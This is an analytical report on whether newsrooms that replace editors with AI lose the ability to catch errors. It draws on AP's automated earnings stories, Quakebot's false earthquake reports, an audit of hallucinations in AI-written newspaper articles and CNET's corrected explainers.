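# Does replacing editorial staff with AI erode the human capacity to catch AI errors?

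## What editors catch, and what the question asks

News organisations have traditionally had someone other than the reporter read a story before publication to find mistakes of fact, sense, law and language. Many now also use artificial intelligence (AI) to draft, summarise, rewrite or edit stories, and they commonly promise that a person will review the output before they use it. This rule is usually called a human in the loop. Ramaa Sharma interviewed 20 newsroom leaders, experts and academics for the Reuters Institute's *From guidelines to architecture* (2026) and found that almost all the newsrooms still relied on human review as their main safeguard. Trattner (2026), in *I have a front-row seat to Norway’s cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment*, described Norwegian newsrooms that use AI on more than 200 stories a day and have a person check every one.

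Reviewing requires staff, and many publishers expect to employ fewer people. In FT Strategies and WAN-IFRA's *Future Newsrooms Study 2026*, a survey of 448 newsrooms, 43% of respondents agreed that AI would reduce their newsroom's staff within three years, while 39% expected to publish more over the next twelve months. In 2023, the publisher of the German tabloid *Bild* told staff in a leaked email that the jobs of page editors and proofreaders, among others, would no longer exist in their old form, according to Sydney Business Insights' *Replacing news editors with AI is a worry*. *Bild* later denied that AI would directly replace editors.

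Cuts of this kind, including the 2026 layoffs at the American newspaper chain McClatchy, raise the question of whether a newsroom that replaces editorial staff with AI also becomes worse at catching the AI's errors. Error-catching capacity here means the share of errors in drafts that a newsroom finds and corrects before publication.

### From reporter to copy editor

In the traditional process described in Vento's *As copy desks vanish, ‘the stakes are higher’ for newsrooms*, a reporter writes the story while working with one or two desk editors. The draft then goes to a copy editor and back to the original editor before publication. The desk editor, or assigning editor, decides what to cover and who should cover it, so they read the draft mainly to judge the reporting, including whether the story has a point and whether the reporter has spoken to the right people. The copy editor (in Britain,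 a sub-editor) checks the finished text without having worked on the story before.

According to the University of Kansas' *What is Copy Editing?*, a copy editor's duties include checking names, dates, places and past events; percentages, totals and tax rates; grammar and house style; and charts and maps. Copy editors also check for libel and write headlines and captions. The Slot's *What Exactly Is a Copy Editor?* describes how some large copy desks check stories twice. An editor on what American newspapers call the rim does the main edit, then a senior colleague in the slot reviews the story and its headline.

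The most useful catches are often small contradictions. In *Editors and how they work*, Collins describes a building that costs $5.5 million in one paragraph and $5.6 million in another. Both sentences are grammatical and either figure could be true, so only someone who keeps the whole story in mind will notice the problem. Collins, a former reporter, recalls that colleagues used to say "the desk'll catch it" to reassure themselves on deadline.

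Copy editors are valuable partly because they are removed from the reporting. The American journalism institute Poynter describes them as far enough from it to read a story as the public will, and close enough to change the story. Merrill Perlman, a former director of copy at the *New York Times*, told Vento that everyone who handles a story now has a vested interest in it, which the copy editor did not. The *Times* eliminated its copy desk in 2017, and the *Texas Tribune* laid off its whole desk in 2023. In 2020, a London School of Economics blog republished an article by the editor Shane Creevy with an introduction that described sub-editors as often the first in line for cuts. Publishers were thus removing these jobs well before language models could write a passable news story, so AI may not have caused a fall in accuracy that follows a recent cut.

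### Where AI enters

AI now writes some of the text that editors check and does some of the checking. The Reuters Institute's *AI adoption by UK journalists and their newsrooms* surveyed 1,004 British journalists in late 2024. Thirty per cent used AI at least monthly for grammar checking or copy-editing, 16% to write parts of articles such as headlines, 12% for fact-checking or verification, and 10% for first drafts. AI was therefore three times as common in copy-editing as in first drafts, though the survey's definition of AI was broad enough to include simple rule-based software. In Australia, Medianet (2026) found that 54% of journalists personally used generative AI, up from 37% in 2024, most often to summarise documents.

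Newsrooms differ in how much work they give to AI. According to Bucy and Jalalian Ebrahimi (2026), in *AI is reshaping newsrooms, but not in the same way*, the news agency Reuters uses automation to speed up financial reporting and has journalists verify all AI-generated content, while the BBC uses AI for summaries, editing and translation and requires human review. AI summaries already reach many people. Simon (2026), in *AI is becoming an information gateway*, reported that on average 20% of respondents in nine countries had seen a bullet-point AI news summary in the past week. The most automated outlets are largely run by AI agents, which are programs that carry out a chain of tasks with little supervision. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *AI-native newsrooms run by autonomous agents are already publishing news*, found such outlets in Canada, Croatia, Italy and the United States, with varying amounts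 of human review. One of them, RuntimeWire, published a story about six minutes after its founder entered a conference transcript.

In this debate, "AI" refers to two different technologies. Template automation inserts figures from a data feed into sentences that people wrote in advance. The best-known example is the Associated Press's automated earnings reports, which began in 2014. Errors in template automation come from bad data or a badly written rule and tend to repeat from story to story, so an editor who corrects the rule prevents the same error in later stories. A language model composes new text word by word and can hallucinate, which means stating something found in no source, such as an invented quotation. Because the text is new each time, one accurate draft does not guarantee that the next will be accurate, and someone has to check each one. A model can also add a fabricated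 detail when it summarises or edits a person's accurate copy.

### Four conditions for catching an error

An error in a draft gets corrected only if someone reads the draft, notices the doubtful passage, judges it to be wrong, and has the time and authority to change it.

Newsrooms were publishing stories without copy-editing them long before AI. John Russial's survey of 155 American newspapers found that only half always copy-edited the stories they posted online, as his colleague Scott Maier wrote in 2009 in Nieman Reports' *Let's Talk*. A quarter of the papers with a circulation above 100,000 never did.

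An editor needs attention to notice a possible error, as with the building that has two prices, and knowledge, or an idea of where to look, to judge whether it is one. An editor may pause at the name of a local farmers' organisation and still not know whether it has an apostrophe, or may find a quotation oddly neat without being able to tell that nobody said it. The blog's introduction to Creevy's article lists institutional knowledge among the things sub-editors bring. That would include a memory of the newsroom's subjects and past coverage, which can settle such doubts in seconds.

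Even an editor who is sure of a mistake may be unable to act. Poynter's *Copy Editing Protocols* (2018) describes unwritten rules at the *St. Petersburg Times* in Florida, where the head of the copy desk did not want new copy editors ringing the bureaus "with questions about every little thing." The rule made the desk more efficient but discouraged queries, and when a copy editor decides not to ring, a doubt goes unchecked. AI adds to the pressure on time. The head of AI product at the Indian news site Scroll told the Reuters Institute that the site now limits how much AI-assisted output its staff must review, because the close reading it demands was tiring them out.

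An error is caught only if all four conditions hold, so the share caught is the product of four proportions, each measured among the errors that met the previous conditions. If each proportion were 95%, for example, the newsroom would catch 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 81% of errors. If the proportion noticed fell to 70% and the other three stayed at 95%, the share caught would drop to about 60%. Inattention alone can therefore reduce the share caught by about a quarter, even if the newsroom keeps its review rule, its experts and its deadlines.

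The case against replacing staff can now be put as an argument with four premises:

1. AI drafts contain errors that matter.
2. People catch those errors only if all four conditions hold.
3. Replacing editorial staff with AI weakens at least one of the conditions.
4. Nothing else makes up the loss.

If all four are true, the newsroom catches a smaller share of errors than before. The claim that people need all four conditions is close to true by definition, and few would dispute that AI drafts contain some errors. The disagreement is over the effect of replacement and what might compensate for it. A publisher can answer that AI frees editors from routine work and gives them more time to read, which would strengthen the conditions. Or the publisher can concede that human checking weakens but point to other checks, such as a second AI system that compares each draft with its sources. Both replies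 are factual claims, and whether each is true could vary by newsroom.

Discussions of the subject also tend to conflate three problems with the human capacity to catch errors. The capacity is removed when editors leave and nobody reads the draft, or those who remain have too many drafts to read. It goes unused when editors are still competent but have stopped looking closely. It is lost when editors look but cannot recognize errors, because their skill has faded or they never acquired it.

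Removed, unused and lost capacity all look the same from outside, because each lets a mistake into print, but the remedies differ. Hiring restores capacity that a newsroom has removed. A change in workload or working method may bring back unused capacity within days, while lost skill takes long practice to rebuild. One way to tell unused capacity from lost capacity is to give an editor a draft with a mistake they missed, tell them it contains one, and give them time to look. If they find it, they had the skill when they missed it.

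### Counting the errors that reach readers

A weaker check does not by itself mean more mistakes in print. That depends on two other quantities as well, the number of stories and the quality of the drafts:

published errors = stories × error rate per draft × (1 − share caught)

The formula assumes at most one error in each draft. Suppose, using invented figures, that a newsroom produces 100 stories, 10% of the drafts contain an error, and its editors catch 80% of those errors. It then brings in AI, cuts staff and triples its output. Only 5% of the AI drafts contain an error, but the smaller staff catches 60% of the errors.

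| | Before AI | After AI | After AI, with the old total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 100 | 300 | 300 |
| Drafts with an error | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| Share caught | 80% | 60% | about 87% |
| Published errors | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Errors per published story | 2% | 2% | about 0.7% |

The number of published errors triples, from 2 to 6, while the rate per published story stays at 2%. To keep the total at 2, the editors would have to catch 13 of the 15 errors, or about 87%. That is a higher share than the larger staff caught when it handled a third as many stories.

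What people conclude from the same events therefore depends on which measure they use. The publisher can truthfully report that its accuracy has not changed, and a reader who picks one story at random runs the same risk of reading an error as before. But three times as many false statements about the people in the stories are now in circulation. The share of errors that editors catch, which is the relevant measure of human capacity, has fallen by a quarter. Better drafts have kept the published error rate steady, so anyone who looks only at that rate will miss the decline.

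Better drafts can also offset the loss of error-catching capacity, as well as hide it. If only 1% of the AI drafts contained an error, the same weakened staff would publish 1.2 errors in 300 stories, fewer than the old newsroom published in 100. The newsroom can then serve its readers better despite the loss, as long as the drafts stay that good. Six misspelled street names do less harm than one invented confession, but these counts don't reflect that difference.

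### How accurate newspapers were before AI

The obvious comparison is with newspapers that people wrote and edited, which are less accurate than most journalists believe. *News Accuracy in Switzerland and Italy* (Porlezza, Maier and Russ-Mohl, 2012) describes the largest study, a survey that Maier published in 2005. Maier's team sent each of 4,800 local stories from 14 American newspapers to one of the story's sources and asked that person to mark any errors. The sources returned 3,287 stories, or 68%.

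They found at least one factual error in 48% of the stories, and what the researchers call subjective errors, such as a missing essential fact or a quotation out of context, in 46.5%. Jonathan Stray, who reproduces Maier's figures, puts the share with an error of either kind at 61%. The sources considered most of the mistakes minor, rating the factual errors 2.8 on average on a scale from 1 to 7. Mitchell Charnley had already asked the same question of people named in three Minneapolis newspapers in 1936, and they found errors in 46% of the stories.

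Sources are imperfect judges. Some have an interest in how they appear, and reporters often dispute the errors that sources claim to find. But the method alone does not seem to explain the figure. Porlezza and colleagues report that in Ireland in 2009, researchers checked 54 newspaper items themselves and found only 25 free of error.

American newspapers traditionally had at least two full-time editors handle each story, so Maier's 48% is roughly what remained after editing. The kinds of error suggest why so much got past. The most common was misquotation, in 21% of stories, and an editor who has only the draft cannot know what the source said on the telephone. The next was wrong headlines, in 14.7%, which copy editors often write themselves. Elise De Los Santos, a former copy editor at the *Chicago Tribune*, told Vento that she once reworked a baseball headline to fit a single column, and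 it ran with a mistake after one person had looked at it. Editors therefore introduce some errors and lack the means to catch others, and any estimate of what a newsroom loses without them should start from that record.

These surveys are only weak evidence on whether more editing means fewer errors. Swiss sources found factual errors in 60% of stories. One possible reason, according to Porlezza and colleagues, is that European reporters tend to review each other's work, whereas American papers used editors. But they also warn that they studied only five Swiss newspapers and that Swiss sources may be stricter than American ones.

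Above all, Maier measured the errors that newspapers printed, which are the left-hand side of the formula. A published error rate of 48% could result from poor drafts and good editing, or from better drafts and hardly any editing. Published corrections do not help, because they record few of the mistakes. Maier followed 1,220 stories that sources had identified as factually wrong and found corrections for 23 of them, just under 2%. Only about one source in ten had told the newspaper about the error.

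To measure the share of errors its reviewers catch, a newsroom has to know beforehand what is wrong with the drafts. It can do this by adding known mistakes, called seeded errors, and counting how many the reviewers find. If it also rechecks a random sample of its published stories, as Stray proposes, it can work out the drafts' error rate by dividing the published error rate by the share of errors the reviewers missed. In the invented example, the error rate is 2% divided by 0.2, or 10%, for the old drafts and 2% divided by 0.4, or 5%, for the AI drafts.

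## Automated earnings reports: stories published without an editor reading them

In October 2014 the Associated Press (AP), an American news agency, began publishing company earnings stories that no editor had read. These short reports give a company's quarterly profit and revenue and compare them with analysts' forecasts. AP said mistakes became much rarer, which would suggest that editors' reading was not the main thing keeping them out. This makes the stories the best evidence for publishers who defend automation. But AP's claim rests on a few remarks by its managers, and some of the stories misled readers even though every figure in them was right.

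### How AP moved the checking

AP's reporters used to write about 300 earnings stories a quarter and do the calculations themselves. One of them compared the work to "jabbing your eyes out on a daily basis", according to *AP uses automation to increase story output tenfold*, a report of a 2015 talk by Lou Ferrara, the managing editor who oversaw business news. Ferrara began testing automation in December 2012.

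In the new process, analysts at Zacks Investment Research compiled the figures AP had asked for from company filings, press releases and share prices. Wordsmith, a program made by Automated Insights of North Carolina, then turned those figures into text. AP's own journalists decided what the text should contain. Nieman Reports' *Automation in the Newsroom* describes how Philana Patterson, an assistant business editor who had written thousands of earnings stories and edited even more, worked out a handful of storylines with colleagues. They had to consider whether a company had made a profit or a loss, whether it had beaten the analysts' forecast, and how it had done a year earlier. Developers then coded the storylines.

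AP had to give its software exact ranges for when the gap between actual and expected earnings counted as large or small, whereas a reporter can write that a company fell far short of expectations without defining "far". Those ranges determined the wording and whether the gap went into the headline. An editor who sets such a range makes one decision in advance for thousands of stories. AP also kept the stories plain, leaving out analysis the software could have included, because each addition was another chance for error.

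AP planned to check every automated story at first and spot-check them later, Colford wrote in *A leap forward in quarterly earnings stories*. The first stories, on companies such as Hasbro and General Electric, appeared in mid-July 2014. People had checked all of them and found bugs in some, Beaujon reported in *AP's robot-written stories have arrived*. Five reporters compared the drafts with the companies' press releases, checking everything from spelling to arithmetic. When they found a mistake, AP and its two partner companies worked out how to stop it from recurring. Most stories went straight to customers from October.

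By January 2015 AP was producing more than 3,000 earnings stories a quarter, and by the middle of that year about 3,700. According to Nieman Reports, its staff still added their own reporting to the stories on 80 companies and reviewed those on another 220. Those 300 companies were about as many as AP had covered by hand, so most of the unread stories were ones it would not otherwise have published.

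AP said the project freed 20% of staff time, though its managers seem to have meant different things by this. Ferrara told Nieman Reports that it was 20% of the whole business desk's time. In *Automated earnings stories multiply*, Patterson told White that it was 20% of the time staff had spent on earnings reports, which would be a much smaller saving. AP said it cut no jobs and put the time into other reporting. One reporter, for example, travelled to stem cell clinics for a story about how little regulators oversee them.

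### The evidence for "far fewer errors"

Patterson told White in January 2015 that AP had "far fewer errors" than when it wrote the reports manually. Automated Insights used the same phrase in a press release that Poynter (2015) reproduced. Neither gave a figure, and both had a stake in the software, since AP had invested in Automated Insights. Later that year Patterson told Nieman Reports that only two published errors had been traced to the algorithm, but declined to give error rates.

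In an interview in Graefe's *Guide to Automated Journalism* (2016), Ferrara said that the error rate in earnings stories had fallen from about 7% to about 1%, mostly because typos and transposed digits had disappeared. If that is right, unedited software drafts were about one-seventh as likely to contain an error as stories that people had written and edited. This is plausible for work that consists of copying and subtracting figures. Tom Kent, AP's standards editor, called the manual version "a prescription for mistakes".

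But Ferrara did not explain what AP counted as an error or how it looked for errors. When nobody reads a story before publication, the agency learns of a mistake mainly if a customer, a reader or the company complains, and Maier's survey suggests that few people do. So some of the fall from 7% to 1% could be because AP detected a smaller share of its errors. Graefe found that an online search for corrections to Automated Insights stories returned thousands of examples, most of them trivial, such as the wrong home town for a company. Those results do not refute the 1% figure, because AP's customers republish its stories and one correction can appear on many websites.

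Even at face value, the two rates give different answers depending on whether one counts errors per story or in total:

- By hand: 300 stories × 7% = 21 stories with an error each quarter.
- Automated: 3,700 stories × 1% = 37 stories with an error each quarter.

The number of faulty stories in circulation rose by about three-quarters. To keep the total at 21, AP would have needed an error rate below 0.6%. I would not blame AP much for the increase, because most of these companies would otherwise have had no story.

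### The Netflix story

In July 2015 AP reported that "Netflix shares have decreased 71% since the beginning of the year," when they had doubled. A seven-for-one stock split had just taken effect, so anyone who had held one share now held seven, each worth a seventh as much. The price went from around $700 on Tuesday to about $98 on Wednesday, according to Business Insider's *Humans*, but shareholders lost nothing.

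The data that Wordsmith received did not account for the split, so the program compared the price of a new share with the price of an old one. The mistake can be worked backwards:

1. A fall of 71% means that $98 was 29% of the price in January, which must have been about $338.
2. The owner of one share in January now had seven, worth 7 × $98 = $686.
3. $686 divided by $338 is about 2.03, so the investment had doubled.
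4. Dividing 2.03 by 7 gives 0.29, which is where the fall of 71% came from.

The split produced a second false statement in the same story. AP reported in its headline that Netflix had missed Wall Street's forecasts, because the company had earned 6 cents a share and analysts had expected 32. But the 32 cents was for pre-split shares, as Splinter's *Did a robot reporter screw up the AP's Netflix earnings story?* pointed out. Divided by seven, the forecast was between 4 and 5 cents, and Netflix had beaten it. Outlets including the *Los Angeles Times* and CNBC carried the story. AP corrected it, but uncorrected copies stayed online.

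Patterson thought it wrong to blame automation: "If the data's bad you get a bad story." The error did come from bad data, but copy editors are there to catch other people's errors, and this story was published without any such check. Wordsmith was not set up to flag a sudden fall of 71%. An editor on the business desk would have had reason to doubt the figure even without knowing about the split, since Netflix was the best-performing stock in the S&P 500 that year. The desk had people who knew enough to catch the error, but apparently none of them read the story in time.

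AP could also have caught the error with a rule that holds back any story in which the share price moves by more than half in a day, or in which earnings differ from the forecast by a factor of five. The rule would catch the next split too, though someone would have to check the occasional real crash. But someone has to think of such a rule beforehand. Patterson said of writing the rules that "even then you might not think of every variable."

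Spot checks would not have helped much either, because they are good at finding faulty rules but rarely catch errors caused by rare events. If a badly written rule spoils one story in ten, an editor who reads 30 stories at random has a 96% chance of seeing at least one bad one and can then fix the rule. If only one story in 3,700 is wrong, because something unusual happened at one company, the chance that it is among the 30 is less than 1%.

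### Accurate figures in misleading stories

On August 1, 2017, the sportswear company Under Armour announced a restructuring that would include layoffs and cost between $110 million and $130 million that year. Its shares closed 10% lower. AP's automated story reported a quarterly loss of $12.3 million and results that exceeded Wall Street's expectations, but it did not mention the restructuring. *What can't be captured by a computer writing earnings stories* (Roush, 2017) quotes a piece by the journalist Max Frumes complaining about the omission.

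Telaria, a small American video advertising company, had a similar complaint. It had to restate part of its revenue in February 2016, so its new figures were not comparable with the old ones. AP reported a 30% fall in revenue. Andrew Posen, Telaria's head of investor relations, said that the shares dropped by 15% and that the story was not incorrect but lacked the context of the restatement. *How automated earnings stories may miss the news* (Roush, 2018) quotes his account from *IR Magazine*. Posen had an interest in blaming the coverage, and investors could read the company's own announcement, so it is hard to say how much of the drop AP's story caused.

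These stories agreed with the data, so checking them against it would not have helped. The Under Armour story went wrong because the template had no place for a restructuring. That would have counted as a subjective error in Maier's survey. Ferrara's figures improved mainly because typos and transposed digits disappeared, so we can learn very little from them about omissions of this kind.

A reporter writing the Under Armour story by hand would have had the press release open and would probably have noticed the layoffs. But AP's manual stories were also short and hurried, and nobody seems to have counted how often they left out something important. One remedy is to have software search each press release for words such as "restructuring" or "restated" and pass those companies to a reporter, who would still need to be able to tell whether a restatement matters.

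### What the trading study measured

The most rigorous research on AP's automated stories concerns their effect on the stock market. Elizabeth Blankespoor, Ed deHaan and Christina Zhu studied 2,433 mostly small companies whose earnings AP had not covered before (Simmons, 2017). AP phased in the new stories over about a year, so the researchers could compare trading in companies that had begun to receive coverage with trading in those that had not. The stories came out hours after the companies' own press releases and contained no new information, so any effect had to come from summarising and spreading what was already public.

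Trading in a company's shares around its earnings announcement rose by 11% on average once the coverage began. It also became easier to buy or sell the shares without moving the price, and the researchers found no sign of added volatility. An earlier draft reported an increase in trading of about 38%, according to Nieman Lab, so the estimate depends a good deal on the method.

The study shows that people act on these stories, so errors in them could cost someone money. It is sometimes cited as evidence that automated journalism works, and for the market it may well be, but the study did not check the stories for errors. Trading volume would rise in the same way if investors were acting on a wrong figure. The absence of extra volatility suggests that the stories did not regularly send prices in the wrong direction, though an occasional error like the one in the Telaria story would not show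 up in an average over more than 2,000 companies.

### Quakebot and RADAR

Since 2011, the *Los Angeles Times* has used a program called Quakebot to turn earthquake alerts from the US Geological Survey (USGS) into short drafts. A staff member was supposed to review each draft and then publish it with a single click. In May 2015, sensors in California picked up large earthquakes in Japan and Alaska, and the USGS mistakenly reported them as three earthquakes in California. The *Times* published a story on each false report. Graefe concluded that the editor had trusted the algorithm without checking the information.

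On June 21, 2017, the USGS sent out a false alert for a magnitude 6.8 earthquake. Route Fifty's *Automation error sends tremors through California* (2017) explains that the alert was triggered when Caltech researchers corrected the location of the 1925 Santa Barbara earthquake in an old record. The alert was dated June 29, 2025, eight years in the future. The *Times* published a Quakebot story and soon retracted it, according to CBS News' *USGS Embarrassed By Fake Quake Report*. Anchorage Daily News' *A massive earthquake was reported in California on Wednesday by mistake* (2017) reported that the USGS announced the error on Twitter shortly after the alert but took about an hour to email subscribers a correction.

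News organisations across the United States had received the same email, but according to *California earthquake alarm sounded*, the date kept most of them from acting on it. This is close to a direct comparison of people and software given the same bad input, and the people did better. However, if someone at the *Times* did read the draft before it was published, that person also missed the year.

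Simple rules could also have caught both Quakebot errors. A program can reject any date in the future. During the false alarms of 2015, the USGS was already counting how many tweets per minute contained the word "earthquake". The count was zero, compared with 56 for the real earthquake off Japan. An independent source like this is arguably a better check on an alert than an editor who has only the alert.

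RADAR, a British service run with the news agency Press Association, shows how a newsroom can organise checks on the rules its software follows. Its journalists find government data broken down by area, interview people for the national background, and write a template that the software fills in for each place. Six journalists produced around 8,000 local stories a month this way, according to Nicholas Diakopoulos of Northwestern University in State of Digital Publishing's *Artificial intelligence-enhanced journalism offers a glimpse of the future*. At five minutes each, reading every story would take about 670 hours a month, or the full working time of four of the six journalists.

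They use three checks instead. One journalist reads a sample of the finished stories, and another traces the claims back to the original data. An editor then checks the template's logic for errors and omissions. The sample will probably reveal a faulty template, as spot checks would at AP. If the original source is correct, tracing the claims could catch bad data, which reading the stories would not reveal. And because the journalists write a new template for each set of data, someone thinks about the context each time, whereas AP applied a fixed set of rules to whatever happened to a company that quarter.

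*AI-powered journalism* reported that the computer scientist Anya Belz still thought editors had to check automated news for factual errors and missing context. Diakopoulos gives no error rate for RADAR, so it is unknown how well the three checks work.

### How far the AP case carries

I think the AP case refutes a simple version of the argument against automation, in which accuracy must fall once editors stop reading every story. The argument's fourth premise, that nothing else makes up for the lost checking, was false at AP, at least for typos and arithmetic. People checked the data when Zacks compiled it and checked the rules when AP wrote and tested them. Checking the data and rules is a better use of an editor's time than finding the same transposed digits every quarter.

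AP's experience is much weaker evidence that a newsroom could install the software and then do without its editors. By its own account, AP kept its business staff and had them watch the 300 companies that mattered most. The rules were good partly because Patterson had spent years doing the job by hand and knew what an earnings story needed. The rules also needed upkeep. According to Nieman Lab, AP was sending the stories out without human intervention in 2017, but company details changed from quarter to quarter, and its journalists still had to watch for errors and correct them.

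We also don't know whether AP's editors remained as good at spotting a wrong figure after they stopped producing hundreds of these stories a quarter, because nobody appears to have tested them. They still reported on the largest companies, which would have kept them in some practice. The wider evidence on deskilling comes from other kinds of work.

The results apply even less well to language models, which have no template for an editor to read. AP could reasonably stop reading each story because the software could only fill in sentences whose form people had already approved.

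### AP's earnings stories now

AP was still using the old system in late 2025. Associated Press' *Allstate* (2025), a November story about the insurer, carries the same credit to Automated Insights and Zacks as the 2014 stories, and its sentences follow almost the same pattern as AP's January 2015 report on Apple. Associated Press' *AllianceBernstein* (2025), published that autumn, has the "(AP)" tag twice in its opening line on the website of the Washington radio station WTOP. A person reading the story would have deleted one of the tags, although the website may have introduced the repetition.

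AP is more cautious about newer kinds of AI. Its July 2026 guidelines allow journalists to use AI for tasks such as translation, summaries and headlines, but require a journalist to review all AI output, according to MediaPost's *AP Revises Its AI Newsroom Guidelines* (2026). Read literally, that requirement would also cover the earnings stories, unless AP does not count templates as AI.

Some people at the agency want to go further. *It's bots vs. reporters at the AP* (Tani, 2026) published internal messages in which a senior product manager for AI suggested that reporters could gather quotes and have a language model write the story. The manager also told colleagues that resistance was "futile". Several journalists objected angrily, and AP said the discussion did not represent its position.

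A month later AP offered buyouts to some of its American journalists, more than 120 of them by the union's count, as it moved away from its focus on newspapers. Fortune's *Associated Press starts offering buyouts to newspaper journalists amid wider AI transformation* (2026) connects the offers with the decline of the newspaper business and a search for new revenue, including from AI companies, and does not mention the earnings stories. AP's 2014 promise that automation would not eliminate jobs covered only those stories.

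## Errors in published articles written with language models

A newsroom that drafts with a language model has no template to approve in advance, so it has to find the errors in each draft. Many errors have reached readers since 2023, some through outlets that still had editors.

### Why the errors are hard to see

The false claim about Netflix shares was startling, but a language model's mistakes tend to be plausible because it composes sentences from words that are likely to go together. In 2025 the *Suncoast News* quoted a local official as saying at a public meeting, "We're not trying to silence anyone," which is the sort of thing officials often say. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, compared the article with the meeting's transcript and could not find that quotation or most of the others. Most were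 paraphrases of what people had said, or similar to it.

An editor who has only the draft cannot catch a false quotation, whether it came from AI or a person. A reporter who misquotes someone has at least heard them speak, so the editor can ask the reporter what the person said. But when AI supplies the quotation, the reporter may be as sure of it as the editor is.

Searching for a quotation may not reveal that it was invented. What's New in Publishing's *The Risk of AI* describes an AI-assisted story in *The Economic Times* that included an invented remark attributed to the disinformation researcher Nina Jankowicz. Search engines indexed the story, other sites copied it, and versions of the remark began to appear in chatbots' answers. An editor who then searched for the quotation could have found what looked like confirmation.

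The errors also differ from one draft to the next, unlike those from a bad rule at AP. Suppose a language model writes 200 drafts a day and 5% of them contain an error, each unrelated to the others. An editor who reads 30 drafts at random and catches everything in them will remove one or two of the ten errors, and those corrections won't fix any of the errors in the other 170 drafts.

Language models do tend to make certain kinds of errors, though, and editors can learn them. In *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025) gave three AI tools up to 300 news articles, court papers and academic papers about the American legal fight over TikTok, and asked questions a reporter might ask. Of the 40 answers, 12 contained at least one hallucination. A few contained made-up quotations, but the tools hardly ever invented a name or a number. More often they added a claim about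 a document's purpose or intended readers, or presented one senator's opinion as fact.

Hagar and his co-authors consider such errors harder to spot than a wrong name or date, because they sound plausible and fit what the reader expects. Copy editors traditionally check names, dates and totals, so an editor who works through the usual list could approve a draft that overstates the evidence. To catch the overstatement, the editor has to compare the draft with its sources, which takes much longer than reading it.

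### The audit of 186,000 newspaper articles

Russell's team made the largest attempt so far to measure how much AI text newspapers publish. They collected 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers put online between June 15 and September 15, 2025, and ran each through Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text. Pangram labelled 5.2% of the articles as AI-generated and another 3.9% as a mixture of human and AI writing, about 9% in all.

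The researchers then checked 200 articles by hand. Of the 100 that Pangram had labelled AI-generated, 41 contained at least one hallucinated claim, compared with 5 of the 100 it had labelled human-written. One of the 41, an article in *The Advocate-Messenger* about the newspaper's own history, said the paper is printed five days a week, when it is printed twice a week. Anyone on the staff could have corrected this, so either nobody there read the article or somebody read it without noticing the error.

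The researchers counted any factual inaccuracy as a hallucination, whoever was responsible. The *LA Sentinel*, for example, published the claim that 52% of American women are on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme, when the true figure is 19%. The sentence begins "We know that", so it may be an accurate quotation of a speaker who was wrong.

The study's detector, Pangram, is probably not a serious weakness, even though some of the study's authors work for the company that makes it. Independent researchers found that Pangram wrongly flags 0.08% of human texts. At that rate, only about 150 of the 17,059 flagged articles would be false alarms. A rival detector, GPTZero, classified 108 of 500 articles that Pangram had flagged as human-written. The two programs treat text that mixes human and AI writing differently, which may explain much of the disagreement.

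The hand check has more important limits. It left out the mixed articles, which make up 43% of those flagged and presumably include many that a reporter wrote and then polished with AI. It was also small. Allowing for chance, the true rates could be from about 32% to 51% for the AI articles and from 2% to 11% for the human ones, which is still a wide gap. The articles date from the summer of 2025, so they reflect the models that newspapers had then.

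The 5% rate for human-written articles is far below Maier's 48%. Maier asked people who had been at the events, whereas an outside checker can test only what the public record covers, so both of the new figures are probably too low. If they held for the whole collection, about 4,000 AI-generated articles and about 8,500 human-written ones would contain a false claim. The human-written count is larger because people still wrote nine-tenths of the articles.

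Like Maier's figure, the 41% is a rate of published errors, so it does not show what share of faulty drafts the newspapers caught. If half of the AI drafts contained an error, the newspapers caught 18% of the faulty ones. If every draft contained one, they caught 59%. The audit provides no evidence on which is more likely.

### Small newspapers use more AI

AI use also varied with newspaper size. Pangram flagged 9.3% of articles at newspapers with a circulation below 100,000 and 1.7% at larger ones. Small papers generally have fewer editors, so thin staffing and AI drafting tend to occur together. A paper with one overworked editor might print many errors whether a person or a program wrote the drafts, so the gap between 41% and 5% could partly reflect differences between newspapers.

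The small size of the papers is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Small papers also published most of the human-written articles, since about three-quarters of the articles with a known circulation came from papers selling 50,000 copies or fewer. If such papers printed a false claim in 41% of everything they ran, the rate among human-written articles would be around 30%, but it was 5%. A good part of the difference must therefore come from the AI articles themselves or from the particular papers that ran them.

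It is harder to rule out that the difference between small and large newspapers comes from the particular papers sampled. Heavy AI use is concentrated in a minority of small newspapers, and many of the others use little or none. Among papers with a circulation below 100,000, the average share of articles flagged for AI use was 8.5%, but the median was only 2.9%. The difference between small and large papers was statistically significant in one test that compared whole newspapers, but not in another.

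AI use also varied by owner, from below 1% at Hearst to above 15% at the chains Boone Newsmedia and CherryRoad Media. An owner that adopts AI to save money may well have cut its editors first. But Russell and colleagues had only circulation figures, mostly from 2019, and no count of editors, so their audit cannot show whether the published errors were due to bad drafts or missing editors.

A comparison within each newspaper would get closer to an answer. The same researchers collected 20,132 articles by ten veteran reporters, who used no AI before ChatGPT and used it in about 40% of their articles in 2025. Fact-checking each reporter's human-written and AI-written articles from the same year would keep the reporter and the editors roughly constant.

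### Who read the text before publication

Individual cases sometimes show who checked an article. Tobitt (2026) keeps a running list of them in *AI in journalism*, for the British trade publication Press Gazette. In some, nobody at the newspaper had checked the article. For example, the *Chicago Sun-Times* published a summer reading list in 2025 that included nonexistent books, and admitted that its editors had not reviewed the section before it was published.

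In July 2026 *Marie Claire Australia* published a film article containing a chatbot's comment that one phrase "lands more naturally" than another. The leftover comment was an accidental test of the magazine's editing, similar to a seeded error, which is planted to see whether reviewers catch it. Recognizing that it didn't belong there takes no knowledge of cinema, so whoever was responsible for the final text cannot have read that paragraph very carefully.

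At other outlets, people who could have caught the errors reviewed the text and missed them. The technology site CNET began using AI to draft short financial explainers in late 2022. Its editors wrote the outlines, then expanded and edited the AI's drafts. After outsiders pointed out factual errors in one story, the same team audited all 77 stories and issued corrections on 41.

The editor-in-chief said that a small number needed substantial correction and that others had smaller faults such as transposed numbers, a type of mistake that AP's templates had almost eliminated. Language models have improved enormously since then, so CNET's error rate is out of date, but the episode still shows that editors can miss errors they are able to catch. CNET's editors missed the errors the first time and found them once they knew to look. They had not lost the capacity to catch errors, but had lacked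 the attention or time to use it.

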